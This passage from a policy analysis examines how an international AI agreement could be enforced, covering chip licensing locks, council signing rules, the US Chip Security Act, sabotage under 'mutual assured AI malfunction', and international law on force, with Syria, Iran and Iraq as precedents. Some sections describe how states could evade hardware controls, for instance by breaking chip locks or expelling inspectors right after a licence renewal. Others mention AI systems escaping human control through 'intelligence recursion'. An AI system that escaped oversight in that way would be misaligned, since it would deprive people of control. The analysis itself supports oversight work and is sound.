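For a council of two, requiring only one signature would be useless, because each government could sign for its own chips. If both had to sign, either could stop the other's runs by not signing. Scher and colleagues did not include this arrangement in their draft, but they mention it, and a version with more countries, as a possible way to discourage withdrawal from the agreement. If a country left, the others would stop approving its licences.

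If every signatory must sign, adding signatories makes accidental shutdowns more common. Suppose five governments share the power and each has a 99% chance of signing a legitimate daily renewal on time. If all five must sign and their failures are independent, a renewal fails about 18 times a year. If any three are enough, one fails about once in 280 years, but three allied governments could then keep a prohibited run going over the objections of the other two.

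*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers requiring a supermajority to approve new rules for the chips, and keeping the old rules in force longer when governments disagree. Extending a training permission during a dispute would defeat its purpose, because a government accused of a prohibited run could keep the run going by prolonging the dispute.

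The keys also need protection. A thief who copied them could license any number of chips, and someone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several countries and using different keys for different batches of chips.

### What exists in 2026

These licences are still mostly designs. Petrie's would have to be built into a future generation of chips. It is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie treats stopping a government with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious goal, but governments would be the most important potential violators of an AI agreement.

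Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the separate processor is feasible, but they expect strong physical security and good verification methods to take several years, and early versions to be less secure. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms. They still expected two to five years of development before governments could rely on one against a state that cheats secretly, plus one or two years to retrofit existing chips.

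Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could be ready within a year and would work on existing hardware. Well-resourced violators might be able to tamper with it. They cite Intel as a commercial precedent because it can activate additional features in some of its server processors after selling them. But Intel's customers want the extra features, while an operator under an AI agreement may want to remove the restriction.

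The US Congress is considering a more modest requirement in the Chip Security Act, which is meant to detect the smuggling of advanced AI chips, particularly to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would require exported chips to have a security mechanism within a year of enactment. The mechanism would show whether someone had diverted the chips, but periodic inspections of the buyer's site could satisfy the rule. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards.

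Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 2026 the last senator whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. If passed, the law would reveal where chips are but would not stop them from running. An authority could still use that information for licensing, by refusing to renew the licence of a chip that had left its declared site.

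The industry disagrees about whether even tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

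### Chips without locks and states that expel inspectors

Licensing does not constrain chips that can run without a licence. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips escaped the system, that would be about 200,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 100,000. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it would not disappear just because newer, licensed chips came to outnumber them. A country with its own chip factories could also leave the system by making chips without locks, although Petrie and colleagues expect this to happen gradually.

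Licensing helps against smuggling, because a stolen or diverted chip stops working once its allowance runs out. To detect runs at undeclared sites with older or unlicensed chips, the council would still need intelligence, chip records and challenge inspections, and those runs would continue until someone stopped them.

If a government expels the inspectors from a declared site, the machines keep running whether or not they have written permission, and the council is back to imposing penalties. Licensed chips would stop by themselves when the license expired, provided the keys were outside the country and nobody had broken the locks. A government that planned ahead would expel the inspectors just after a renewal. With a weekly term, it could then use 10,000 H100s to reach 2.4 times the ceiling before the chips stopped, but even 100,000 H100s would complete only about 5% of a frontier run.

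The government would still have the hardware, and its engineers could try to break the locks. Even if they succeeded after some months, the delay would give other countries time to respond. That delay is probably the strongest argument for putting the licence in the chip, since an interim order would have little effect on a government that had already broken the agreement openly.

### When a lapse stops legitimate work

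A lost connection or an unrelated dispute could also cause a lapse that stops a hospital's diagnostic software or a company's customer service. Petrie would make licences valid for days, so that operators have time to restore communication or send a licence by satellite or courier. At a site with 100,000 chips, a term of days would let a violator pass the ceiling. But a hospital with 100 H100s would need almost ten months to reach it, so it could safely have a six-month permission. The term should be shorter for larger clusters.

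However, many hospitals rent computing from large data centres, where a long licence term would be risky. For such cases, Petrie and colleagues propose that chips always allow a set of basic uses, even after their licences expire. These could include any work on a small enough cluster and running specific finished models that the authorities have approved as safe. A data centre could then keep running an approved medical model while its permission to train was suspended. Most chips that only run finished models might never need a licence.

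This would solve most of the problem for legitimate users, but it depends on the more selective chips, which do not exist yet. It would also make mistakes hard to correct. The authorities could not reliably force owners to install a new version of the basic rules, so a loophole might remain open for as long as the chips lasted. They also could not withdraw approval from a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

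### When a rival withholds permission

A government could also refuse a renewal just to hold back a competitor. If China declined to renew the licences of an American site with 100,000 H100s, the idle chips would cost about $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. The United States could refuse Chinese renewals in return, which might deter both governments, but the country with fewer chips would have less to lose. Article IV of the report draft sets no deadline for inspectors to approve a run and does not require them to justify a refusal.

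Governments and manufacturers already worry about the power to disable chips remotely. In July 2025, after American proposals for tracking exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia responded publicly that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because attackers could exploit them. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept licences that only the other could sign.

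Petrie and colleagues would limit abuse by having chips enforce general rules that apply to everyone, because separate decisions about each site make it easier to target a rival. They would also like authorities to be able to prove which licences they had issued or refused. An AI agreement could require a written reason for every refusal and let a neutral panel overrule it. It would also have to settle whether training may continue while the panel deliberates. If the panel took ten days and training stopped, a rival could delay a competitor by ten days on any pretext. If training continued, 100,000 H100s could reach 34 times the ceiling in that time.

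A sensible compromise would be to stop the training but let the chips keep running approved models for customers. The developer would lose time on its new model but keep most of its revenue. How much the delay matters depends on what the agreement allows. MIRI's report draft bans all frontier training, and the largest run it allows would take 10,000 H100s less than three days, so a ten-day delay would rarely give a rival much of an advantage. Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, companies that pass their audits could continue developing frontier models, and one of them might lose its lead after repeated delays. Such a treaty would need a faster panel and a penalty for unjustified refusals.

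## Action by individual states when the council is slow

A government that expects a rival to finish a dangerous run before the council decides has little reason to wait for the review, and can act as soon as its own evidence convinces it. Suppose it needs ten days after detection to sabotage a 146-day frontier run. On Gan's assumption about discovery, it would have a 90% chance of acting in time if detection took 59 days on average. Under the optimistic council procedure, detection would have to average 46 days for the same chance. The advantage of acting alone is probably larger in practice, because a council may argue for months, and one in which the accused holds a veto may never decide.

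Some unilateral steps are uncontroversial, such as refusing to sell the violator more chips. Cyberattacks and bombing could stop a run already under way, but they could also lead to war.

### What the report draft would allow

Article XII of the draft agreement in MIRI's report lets any party take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is trying or about to try to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions may target parties or outsiders, and include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A government should normally try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, but it may skip these in emergencies and time-sensitive situations.

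That exception would cover most prohibited runs, because a 29-day run would be over before sanctions had any effect. The condition about purpose is stricter. A company that secretly trains a customer-service model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP breaks the ceiling but is not trying to build superintelligence, so Article XII would probably not justify attacking it. A government would need evidence of the developer's intent as well as the number of chips it is using. The article does not specify who judges whether the evidence is credible, so presumably the government that wants to act would decide.

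A government that acts when the council is slow does not need the council's permission. Immediately, or as soon as security allows, it must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which the government will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards and can treat an excessive one like any other violation. But in a council of two that decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself, which no other country could do.

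Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. They prefer to write them down because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and because a written rule can limit misuse. But MIRI also recognises that governments with large clusters of their own may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that they can stop a violator.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

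*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage each other's AI projects even without an agreement. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower every other state, so its rivals would disable any project that came close. If every government expects this, none will try to gain sole control of superintelligence. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to physically attacking a data centre. To keep the situation stable, the three want governments to explain beforehand how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent to rivals.

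The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other. MAIM depends on the timeliness condition because a saboteur has to succeed before the rival's project does, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack.

Critics doubt that governments would notice a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and buildings reveal little about better algorithms, and that DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Intelligence analysts could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that chips stockpiled for a national cloud service are meant for building superintelligence. A government that expects an attack may also decide to attack first.

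In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers and that MAIM would reduce them through transparency and communication. This is a reasonable defence if the alternative is an unregulated race. Under an AI agreement, however, inspectors can examine what the chips are doing before anyone destroys them.

Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter what they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that such recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that with enough transparency governments could agree on an earlier red line. A ceiling on training computation, which inspectors can measure, would be one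 such line.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, adds that governments would struggle to establish who had sabotaged a project. Hendrycks and Khoja think this does not matter, because the risk of sabotage deters regardless of who is behind it. But if a cluster fails and its owner cannot tell a cyberattack from a faulty cooling system, the owner may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

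Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether sabotage would deter at all, because a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, and so may as well try. To use invented numbers, if a project costs $50 billion and success is worth $5 trillion, trying is worthwhile on average when the chance of escaping sabotage is more than 1%. Saboteurs would therefore have to succeed at least 99% of the time to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined government by making it spend heavily on protection. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that sabotage could reliably prevent progress, though it agrees that states will act.

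Better protection could also make the conflict more violent. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that deterrence by sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get in. They rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on such deterrence and low under an internationally coordinated halt. Both researchers work for MIRI, which advocates the halt.

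Researchers at RAND have since proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience. A government that expects to withstand a rival's new model has less reason to bomb a data centre before the run ends. Resilience would help against models that give their owner a moderate advantage, but would do little against a superintelligence that nobody can control.

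### Whether fear of war would be enough

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that an agreement on superintelligence would need strong enforcement. They argue that a state that pursued superintelligence alone would risk an attack by its rivals and might lose control of the system. Even if the state kept control, they argue, a few people could use the system to seize power at home. Once leaders understood these risks, the threat of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

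They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Gan's values for a pause between two countries describe a different situation:

| What happens | Value to the country: Katzke and Futerman | Value to the country: Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 2.5 |
| It advances alone | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1.0 |
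| It holds back while the other advances | 0 | 0.6 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10p and advancing is worth 2p + (1 − p), where p is the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even quite poor verification could sustain the agreement. With Gan's numbers, advancing is better whatever the other country does, and only a credible response to cheating can prevent a country from advancing.

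The disagreement is over how much a country would gain by building superintelligence alone. Nobody has evidence on this, and leaders need not share Katzke and Futerman's view. In their own example, an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if it doesn't, so it would go ahead. They propose verification, which would reassure that government that China was holding back.

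Fear of catastrophe would also do little to prevent small violations, since a model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP doesn't threaten anyone's survival. Fear of conflict deters violations only if some governments might attack. Katzke and Futerman therefore still rely on the possibility of unilateral force, though they hope nobody will have to use it.

### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars states from using force against each other. Without Security Council authorisation, the main exception is self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from an 1841 letter by Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, about a British raid on an American steamer. It required the need for self-defence to be "instant,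 overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

A training run would fail this test. It harms nobody while it is under way, its owner may never use the model as a weapon, and a frontier run leaves months to deliberate. Some lawyers ask instead whether the threatened state will have another chance to prevent the attack. On that view, the last days of a run might qualify if the rival clearly meant to attack with the model and nobody could prevent the attack once the run was finished. But records of chips and electricity would not show what the rival meant to do with the model. Evidence of a planned attack is also likely to be weakest at the start of a run, when stopping the run would be most useful.

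The law fits an accident even less well, because a developer that loses control of a model has not decided to attack anyone. States can sometimes plead necessity when they break a rule to avert a grave and imminent danger, but this plea does not excuse aggression.

Under the report draft, the parties try to solve the problem by agreeing in advance that Protective Actions within the rules are not aggression. There is some precedent for this in the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide. It is disputed whether a government can consent years beforehand to an attack that it opposes when it comes, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Countries outside the agreement have not consented.

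Governments could also abuse anticipatory self-defence. Senaratne and Mahingoda argue, using the conflict between Israel and Iran, that governments have already stretched it from a narrow exception into a broad doctrine of preventive force. If a training run could count as an imminent attack, a government looking for a reason to bomb a rival could point to almost any large data centre.

An attacker must also follow the rules on choosing targets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran used drones to hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damage another in Bahrain (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that before striking a data centre, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that it is a military objective. If the attacker does not have enough information, it must treat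 the site as civilian. A government in a hurry to stop a training run might not have time to gather that information.

Countermeasures are often a better legal fit. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation but is lawful as a response to another state's earlier violation. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible as far as possible. The injured state normally has to demand compliance, announce its plans and offer to negotiate, but it can skip the last two steps if it has to act at once to preserve its rights.

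A party to an AI agreement could use this exception to suspend a contract for chips or freeze assets while the run was still going. It could probably do so even if the violation was not aimed at it, because the Commission's rules treat every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all of them. A state that never accepted the limit has not violated it, so other governments can respond only with steps that are lawful anyway, such as refusing new sales.

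Cyber operations are harder to classify. Blocking a cluster's network connection for a week may qualify as a countermeasure, but destroying its chips looks more like a use of force. Lawfare notes that the existing legal thresholds require demonstrable harm or coercion, so they do not cover merely gaining unauthorised access to another state's training infrastructure. Spying on a run would therefore be easier to defend legally than stopping it.

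### Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The American government later identified it as a nearly finished nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Israel had obtained photographs of the interior about six months earlier and asked the United States to bomb the site. President George W. Bush declined because American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme. A frontier training run would have finished in those six months, so even a government that acts alone can be too slow.

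Neither Israel nor the United States had informed the IAEA. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the ruins. The agency received the American evidence in April 2008. Its inspectors visited once, in June, and Syria then refused further access. The IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June 2011, 1,372 days after the attack. The strike seems to have achieved its purpose, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, but it also destroyed much of the evidence the board needed.

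On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Inspectors were due the next day at the enrichment plant Iran had just declared at Isfahan (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the visit never took place. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The order of events does not prove that the finding caused the attack, which Israel must have planned well before the vote.

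The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, Reuters reported. Before the war, American intelligence estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb. Afterwards it raised the estimate to nine to twelve months. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), relaying a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, says the estimate was unchanged in May 2026. By then the United States and Israel had been fighting a second war against Iran since 28 February and had hit nuclear sites again. The White House maintains that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the facilities.

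If the estimates are right, the bombing added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. One reason it did not add more is that the enriched uranium may have survived. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still could not locate the highly enriched uranium, or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The estimates are also less certain without inspectors to check them.

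Bombing a data centre destroys the chips, as bombing Natanz destroyed centrifuges, but a checkpoint is much easier to move than uranium. A developer that had copied a checkpoint elsewhere would lose only the time needed to find or build another cluster. That could take years for a country without access to chips, or days for one with a suitable cluster ready.

### Whether threats speed up councils or drive out inspectors

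A credible threat of force can make an international body act sooner. Iraq had kept United Nations weapons inspectors out since December 1998, despite almost four years of diplomacy. On 12 September 2002, US President George W. Bush told the General Assembly that the United States would act if the United Nations did not. This threat led Iraq to agree four days later to readmit the inspectors. The Security Council unanimously set tougher terms on 8 November, and inspections resumed on 27 November, 76 days after the speech. An AI council that reacted as quickly could stop a frontier run detected in its first 70 days.

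But the inspectors had been absent because of an earlier use of force. They left Iraq just before the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998, and Iraq did not let them return. Scher and colleagues cite that bombing as a precedent for Protective Actions. In March 2003 the United States invaded even though the inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons and wanted more time. Governments watching these events had reason to doubt that admitting inspectors would protect them.

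Iran has drawn a similar conclusion. Before June 2025, inspectors visited its nuclear sites almost daily, according to The Business Times. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. In November 2026, Iran argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA board that month. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) describes an American assessment that the strikes would probably not soften Iran's position.

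Iran had already restricted the inspectors before the war, ending their wider access in 2021 and removing many of their cameras in 2022. The bombing therefore explains only part of what they have lost. Still, near-daily visits were a lot to lose for a delay of about six months.

Attacks could also slow the council down or stop it from acting. The threat of an attack may hurry the council the first time. But if members come to expect bombing after a finding of non-compliance, those who oppose a war have a reason to vote against the finding or postpone it, and the technical body's staff might hesitate to report a suspicion.

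The threat of attack is most useful if the accused government can reliably avoid an attack by stopping the run and admitting inspectors. Article XII ends a Protective Action once the prohibited activity has ceased, but it has no explicit rule against attacking a site that inspectors are examining. Adding such a rule would give a suspected government a reason to admit inspectors. The rule would need a time limit, or a violator could finish its run while inspectors were arguing about access.

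The danger of losing inspectors depends on how many chips they were monitoring. Suppose a country has a million H100s at declared sites and a secret cluster of 10,000. If another country bombs the secret cluster and the government responds by expelling all inspectors, it can use a hundred times as many chips for prohibited runs as the attack destroyed. Chips that need a foreign licence to run would reduce this danger, but they do not exist yet. If the government has already expelled the inspectors or never joined the agreement, an attack puts no inspections in that country at risk. It could still start a war, and other governments might become less willing to admit inspectors.
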